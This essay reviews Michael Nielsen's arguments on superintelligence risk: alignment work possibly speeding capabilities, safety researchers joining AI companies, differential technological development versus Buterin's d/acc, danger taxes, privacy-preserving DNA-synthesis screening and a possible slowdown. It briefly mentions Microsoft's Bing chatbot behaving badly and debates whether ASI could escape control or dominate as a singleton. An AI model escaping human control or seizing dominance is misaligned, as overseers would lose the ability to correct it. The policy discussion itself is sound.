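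A critic in the same discussion put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks. The critic thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment and had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which would also make regulation harder. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it seemed commercially useless. Microsoft may have trained it without RLHF, but this was a guess.

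In 2026 Nielsen called Christiano's essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". He had answered more fully in the 2025 postscript, where he argues that the pattern will repeat, with each better alignment technique making a more powerful generation of systems acceptable to the public. He doesn't estimate the acceleration, but even 16 weeks is only about 3% of a decade, his low guess for how long ASI will take to arrive. His charge therefore holds only if the effects of many techniques add up, or if the race itself does harm that can't be counted in weeks. Christiano thought there was a better argument that safety-minded people had done harm by helping to train language models at all, which is close to Nielsen's later advice.

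### Replies to the April 2025 talk

One reader of Nielsen's April 2025 talk agreed that much alignment research might make things worse, but suggested aligning ASI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions cannot keep up with. The reader argued that people have often foreseen dangers early, and that an ASI should be able to do at least as well. For example, scientists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and they have warned about mirror life before anyone has made it.

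CFCs are a counterexample, though an ASI might have spotted the problem sooner than people did. The greater difficulty is that other developers could omit the principle. The proposal would work only if the cautious systems were built first and could restrain the others.

Another reader thought an aligned ASI might do that. In this reader's view, differential technological development and other partial defenses only delay the danger. An aligned ASI could provide a stable solution because it could protect people more reliably than any human institution. A third reader objected that such a system would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist. The second reader replied that developers might instruct it to preserve those institutions and intervene only against threats to humanity's existence.

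Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's at the Astera Institute, argued that if the world is heading towards a singleton (a single ASI that dominates everything else), then alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied in the postscript that it would still be a subsidiary goal, which plenty of people were already pursuing. He added that alignment work had probably brought a singleton closer in time but also made one less likely, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

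This reply is too quick. If one system dominates, its values will largely decide what happens to everyone, and calling alignment subsidiary does little to change that. Nielsen's argument is stronger if many organizations build ASI, because aligning each system with its owner would not stop the owners from fighting. The disagreement is largely about how many powerful systems there will be.

Nielsen said that whether ASI gets out of control is not fundamental to whether it poses an existential risk or to how to avert one. In another reply, a reader accepted the first claim but argued that how to avert the risk does depend on control. If people can control ASI, they should concentrate on coordinating its development between companies and countries. If they can't, they might have to pause, try to make ASI benevolent from the start, or prepare to live alongside it. The reader was right. Nielsen's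 argument shows that control would not be enough, but people still need to know whether they can have it.

### Should safety researchers join AI companies?

The people best placed to find out often work at the companies, and some of them have told Nielsen that only insiders can do important safety work. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Nielsen uses a simple model to explain why they might believe this even if it is false. Suppose 10,000 people work sincerely on safety, and the work of 1,000 of them happens to suit AI companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will choose from those 1,000. The other 9,000 are likely to struggle for money and time, and newcomers will notice which topics lead to jobs.

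In the model, everyone who works on safety inside a company favors research that suits it, even though nobody is dishonest or changes their mind. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that this research matters most. The research could still be useful, since work that suits a company can also protect the public. If one in five people in every group were doing vital work, the companies would employ 60 of the people doing it, and the other 1,940 would be elsewhere.

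Nielsen advises people not to work for AGI companies unless those companies are making major sacrifices for non-market safety. He wants to see the sacrifices now, including some lost growth, because promises about the future are easy to make. In 2024 he doubted that any leading company would meet this standard. He said that OpenAI had not kept its early commitments to be open, not-for-profit and subject to a board that put humanity first, and that Anthropic had not kept its commitment to focus on research over products. He argued that the companies that grow fastest will dominate over time, whatever their leaders intend.

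Nielsen was harsher in June 2025, when he wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society. He had badly wanted to conclude that he should return to AI himself, and he worries that even work on defenses will depend more and more on the companies' systems.

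## How could a society produce enough safety, and should it slow down?

Nielsen has no complete plan for supplying the safety that markets leave out, and in the 2026 talk he said people were "nowhere near having such a program". His partial ideas include a tax on the danger that AI companies create and monitoring that would not lead to a police state. People often tell him that proposals for making ASI safe are unrealistic or too slow. He replies that a serious AI disaster would quickly change what counts as realistic, so people should develop the ideas beforehand.

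### Telling protective technology from dangerous technology

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002. He wanted people to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He doubted that any ban on a commercially promising technology could be fully enforced, and with self-replicating nanobots a single violation might be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up vaccines, sensors and protective gear and to delay weapons.

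In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. He thinks public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, even without a law against them. Bottlenecks can also help. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the US government has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up with ASML.

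It is harder to decide which technologies to hold back. Some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials, which plainly make people safer. Nielsen gives five that people dispute:

| Technology | How it could protect people | How it could endanger them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear second strike (the ability to retaliate after an attack) | It deters a first attack | It lets one country devastate another |
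| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | The country behind it has less to fear from retaliation, so it may strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They may help people keep up with ASI | Companies or governments could use them to influence what people think |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | One group could withhold them from another |
| Geoengineering | It may limit global warming | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it |

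Opinions about a technology also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, partly because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would agree today, and wonders how much such opinions depend on which danger people happen to be discussing. Yet he was coming to think that defenders might need superintelligence.

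Nielsen is unsure whether the category is useful for technologies that don't exist yet. He wants independent assessors from varied backgrounds to keep re-evaluating each line of work. In most of his examples, the danger depends on who controls the technology and on what terms. For brain-computer interfaces, he says a lot depends on who owns them, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist. This suggests that a funder may do more good by attaching conditions to a project than by sorting whole technologies into safe and dangerous.

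### How d/acc differs from coceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed his own version of the idea, called d/acc, in November 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that make defense easier than attack, and he distrusts plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will act wisely. One of his models is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. Buterin argues that open and democratic government thrives more easily in such places.

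Under coceleration, which Nielsen proposed a year later, capabilities may advance only while safety stays sufficient. Buterin is concerned less with speed than with what people build and who controls it. A supporter of d/acc can therefore always find something to build, whereas a supporter of coceleration may have to stop. Buterin sees this as an advantage of d/acc, because the AI safety movement mostly tells developers to stop, while d/acc "gives developers something to do". The definition of coceleration also places no limit on concentrated power, which is one of Buterin's main worries.

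*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) calls d/acc "a terrific vision" but finds several gaps. One is that Buterin had not explained how to make protective work more profitable. Nielsen's example is Covid-19 vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He also objects that most people have little control over technology, even when it is open source, because few can modify it.

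Nielsen's most serious objection is that Buterin offered no way to avoid discovering recipes for ruin that nobody could defend against. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to coceleration unless a society is willing to close off whole lines of research. The two men have discussed these questions, and in the 2024 essay Nielsen credits Buterin's Twitter comments with helping to improve the passage on privacy.

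### A tax on danger

To change what is profitable, Nielsen suggests an AI danger tax. This would be a Pigouvian tax, which charges for the harm that each additional unit of an activity does to third parties. A company that pays the tax has to count that harm among its own costs, so it expands only where the benefits exceed the full cost to society.

For example, suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, so the company would owe $100 million a year. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the company should pay $1 billion, and if it is 1 in a million, only $10 million. No one could tell from experience which bill was right, because even at 1 in 10,000, the system would have a 99.9% chance of running for ten years without a disaster.

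Governments have struggled to price much more familiar harms. Nielsen cites rough estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions under three US administrations:

| Administration | Estimated cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Obama | $50 |
| Trump (first term) | Less than $10 |
| Biden | More than $200 |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Nielsen is more struck by the fourfold gap between Obama and Biden, because both were Democrats. Carbon is also the easier case, because people can at least measure emissions in tonnes.

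Nielsen raises most of the objections to the tax himself. An AI system can look safe but be seriously dangerous, just as the physics of 1901 to 1932 looked beneficial before anyone saw that it led to nuclear weapons. For a system that could wipe out humanity, the correct tax would be "essentially unbounded", which amounts to a ban. The tax would also charge harmless users for the acts of a few, as an alcohol tax charges responsible drinkers. Nielsen finds this less unfair with AI, because today's customers help fund more dangerous future systems. He expects many in the industry to oppose the tax.

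Nielsen therefore suggests starting with narrow taxes, for example on misinformation or security vulnerabilities, and learning from them. He also wonders whether a randomly selected jury or a body like the Federal Reserve could adjust the rates. Narrow taxes would be useful practice, but they would cover the harms that are easiest to see, and Nielsen most fears those that nobody can see yet. A tax also rewards a company for making its system safer only if the assessor can tell that it has done so.

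Buterin prefers to begin with legal liability. In January 2025 he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). Courts can assess the damage after it happens, which avoids some of the guesswork. But no company could pay $10 trillion in damages, and nobody could sue after human extinction. For the worst disasters, even a badly estimated tax may deter companies more than liability does.

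### Surveillance that protects freedom

Neither taxes nor lawsuits would deter a doomsday cult, so Nielsen also considers watching for dangerous activity and stopping it directly. Monitoring already protects people, through systems ranging from fire alarms to nuclear inspections. The urban theorist Jane Jacobs argued in 1961 that city streets are safer when many different people are around to notice trouble. But people who watch others also gain power over them, as East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did.

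Nielsen uses the term "provably beneficial surveillance" for monitoring that would both uphold or strengthen liberal values and be sufficient to prevent catastrophic threats to society. He traces the idea to older legal protections. A search warrant, for example, lets the police enter a home only after a judge has agreed, and James Madison's separation of powers lets parts of a government restrain one another. Nielsen wants institutions that audit each other and are deliberately given incentives to act as adversaries. Where possible, he wants technology to enforce the limits, because a trusted authority can always abuse its position.

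Nielsen's main example is DNA synthesis. Customers can send a company a list of DNA letters and receive the matching DNA by mail, and high school students use the technology to engineer organisms for an annual competition. Someone could also use it to make a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 Nielsen found synthetic biology "surprisingly unregulated by law", and companies screened orders under voluntary standards. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who did about 80% of all DNA synthesis, checked their customers and compared orders with a database of regulated pathogens. If someone without permission ordered a sequence too similar to a known pathogen, the company refused the order and told law enforcement. Nielsen thought the standards were relatively weak but expected them to become stronger.

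Screening creates risks of its own. Members kept records of every order for at least eight years and had no duty to delete or encrypt them, so anyone who stole them could learn what customers were planning. Experts in defense can also become attackers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense researcher who had earlier helped with the investigation, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

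Nielsen describes three cryptographic ideas for reducing such risks. He draws on SecureDNA, a collaboration that has built a prototype screening system, and on a proposal by the scientists David Baker and George Church:

- **Private orders.** The screening service checks an encrypted form of the order and never learns the sequence, although the company that makes the DNA still has to know it.
- **Sealed records.** The company keeps an encrypted record that neither it nor the screening service can routinely read. If a new pathogen appears later, investigators can check it against the records, and an outside authority can supply a key to identify the customer, much as a judge issues a warrant.
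- **A secret list.** Encryption hides the list of dangerous sequences, and trusted experts can add to it without anyone else learning what they added.

These ideas partly meet the first condition, since they show that safety does not always require giving up privacy. They do less for the second, because sealed records identify a culprit only after an outbreak has begun, which is too late if the pathogen is dangerous enough. Cryptography also can't stop someone from stealing a key or forcing its owner to hand it over.

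DNA synthesis is also an unusually easy case, because most orders pass through a few specialized companies. By definition, a recipe for ruin needs only typical resources, so there may be no such bottleneck and the authorities might have to monitor everyone. Nielsen expects that small groups may one day build their own synthesis machines, so he wants several layers of defense. One speculative layer is the "immune-computer interface" proposed by the biotechnology entrepreneur Hannu Rajaniemi, in which people would carry sensors that detect pathogens and adjust their immune response. Nielsen notes that attackers could target this device.

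The people who monitor also have to understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. The visitor would see from its size and secrecy that it was important, but would have no idea why anyone wanted to process so much uranium. A project designed by an ASI might puzzle inspectors just as much.

Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance inevitably leads to totalitarianism. He replies that this cannot be true of provably beneficial surveillance, because a system that led to tyranny would not qualify. He is right by definition, but that doesn't show such a system is possible. Someone could likewise define a harmless cigarette without knowing how to make one. Nielsen accepts that provably beneficial surveillance is not obviously possible. In 2026 he asked whether surveillance could have humane values built into its design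 and answered, "Not with current understanding."

In the March 2025 interview with Sina, Nielsen offered some evidence that the connection is not automatic. He said companies such as Google, Apple and Facebook arguably watch people more closely than the Stasi did, yet abuse their power much less than he would expect. He guessed that their employees would refuse to do anything sufficiently horrible, or that selling advertisements is a relatively benign use of the data. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect similar restraint from a government that stays in power through repression and can choose its own staff.

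Nielsen calls provably beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and says this part of the essay was the most unpleasant to write, but he believes long-run safety will probably require more surveillance. He warns that societies are already sliding towards more surveillance in response to crises, often using systems designed by law enforcement. That is a good reason to study better designs, even if a perfect one is impossible.

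### A posthuman world or a precautionary one

A society that cannot defend itself against a discovery might try to avoid making it. Nielsen's 2024 essay ends by describing two broad futures. In the posthuman world, people keep expanding their capabilities and greatly increase non-market safety to match, with AI systems gradually taking over much of the work of supplying it. In the precautionary world, people slow down radically, limiting ASI, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons and other destabilizing technologies while trying to preserve liberal values and abundance as well as they can.

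Nielsen now thinks both worlds are very dangerous, though he first favored the precautionary one. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm. The natural reaction is to brake, but if the motorcycle is going fast enough and the chasm is close, trying to jump may be safer.

Nielsen admits that he barely describes the precautionary world and calls this "a significant shortcoming". He would begin with the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, and he would ask whether such a world would stagnate and eventually collapse. He has found surprisingly little serious thinking about how a society could slow down in a healthy way. The omission also weakens coceleration, because its supporters need institutions that can hold technology back if they find that safety is falling behind.

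Nielsen says he would choose the posthuman world if he felt confident that the organizations building it put non-market safety first. In 2024 he lacked that confidence, so he planned to work on projects that would be useful in either world, including research on danger taxes and surveillance. That is a reasonable plan for one researcher, but it doesn't cover what a government should do if the organizations never earn his confidence.

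Nielsen had little hope of a slowdown when he spoke to Sina a few months later, but some of his own examples are more encouraging. He said that countries have largely refrained from using chemical and biological weapons, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number of nuclear powers to a handful instead of 80 or more. In the essay, he also says that China banned leaded gasoline out of self-interest, and argues that the same motive could make it cautious about ASI. These precedents are useful, but ASI would be harder to give up because so many people expect to profit from it, whereas consumers never wanted nuclear weapons and drivers could switch to unleaded fuel.

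Buterin has moved towards supporting a conditional slowdown. In January 2025 he conceded that his first d/acc essay contained only "vague appeals" against building risky superintelligence, according to Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Co-founder Vitalik Buterin Cites Dangers of AI, Shares Solution*. He proposed a "soft pause" on industrial-scale computer hardware, to be used only if liability rules proved too weak. It would cut the world's available computing power by about 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Windows Central quotes his argument that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of ordinary work.

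Buterin does not want to slow AI yet. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centers, and Buterin replied that people should prepare a pause button instead. He also worried that limits on large data centers could hurt smaller, decentralized ones (Asianet Newsable, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*). In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new data centers until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

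The soft pause brings Buterin closer to coceleration, because it gives d/acc a point at which development would stop. But the pause would last at most two years, while the precautionary world has no planned end. The pause would help only if people used the time to build defenses.

Individual scientists face a similar choice. In the 2026 talk, Nielsen compares two physicists he admires. Joseph Rotblat was the only physicist to leave the Manhattan Project once it was clear the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb. A security chief falsely accused him of spying. Rotblat later helped found and lead the Pugwash conferences on nuclear safety, which helped make the nuclear treaties possible.

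John Wheeler, who also worked on the atomic bomb and later on the hydrogen bomb, lost his brother in the fighting in Italy in 1944. When he was asked whether the project should have ended with the Nazi threat, Wheeler said he regretted only that they had not built the bomb sooner, because it would have saved his brother's life. Nielsen believes, though not with complete certainty, that Rotblat was right to leave. He also believes that Wheeler was wrong to work on the hydrogen bomb.

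Wheeler's regret is a reminder that delay can also lead to deaths. Nielsen says Rotblat knew that leaving would not change whether the Allies built or used the bomb. Rotblat's example supports working on safety more than simply refusing to take part, since he did far more to reduce the danger through Pugwash than by resigning.
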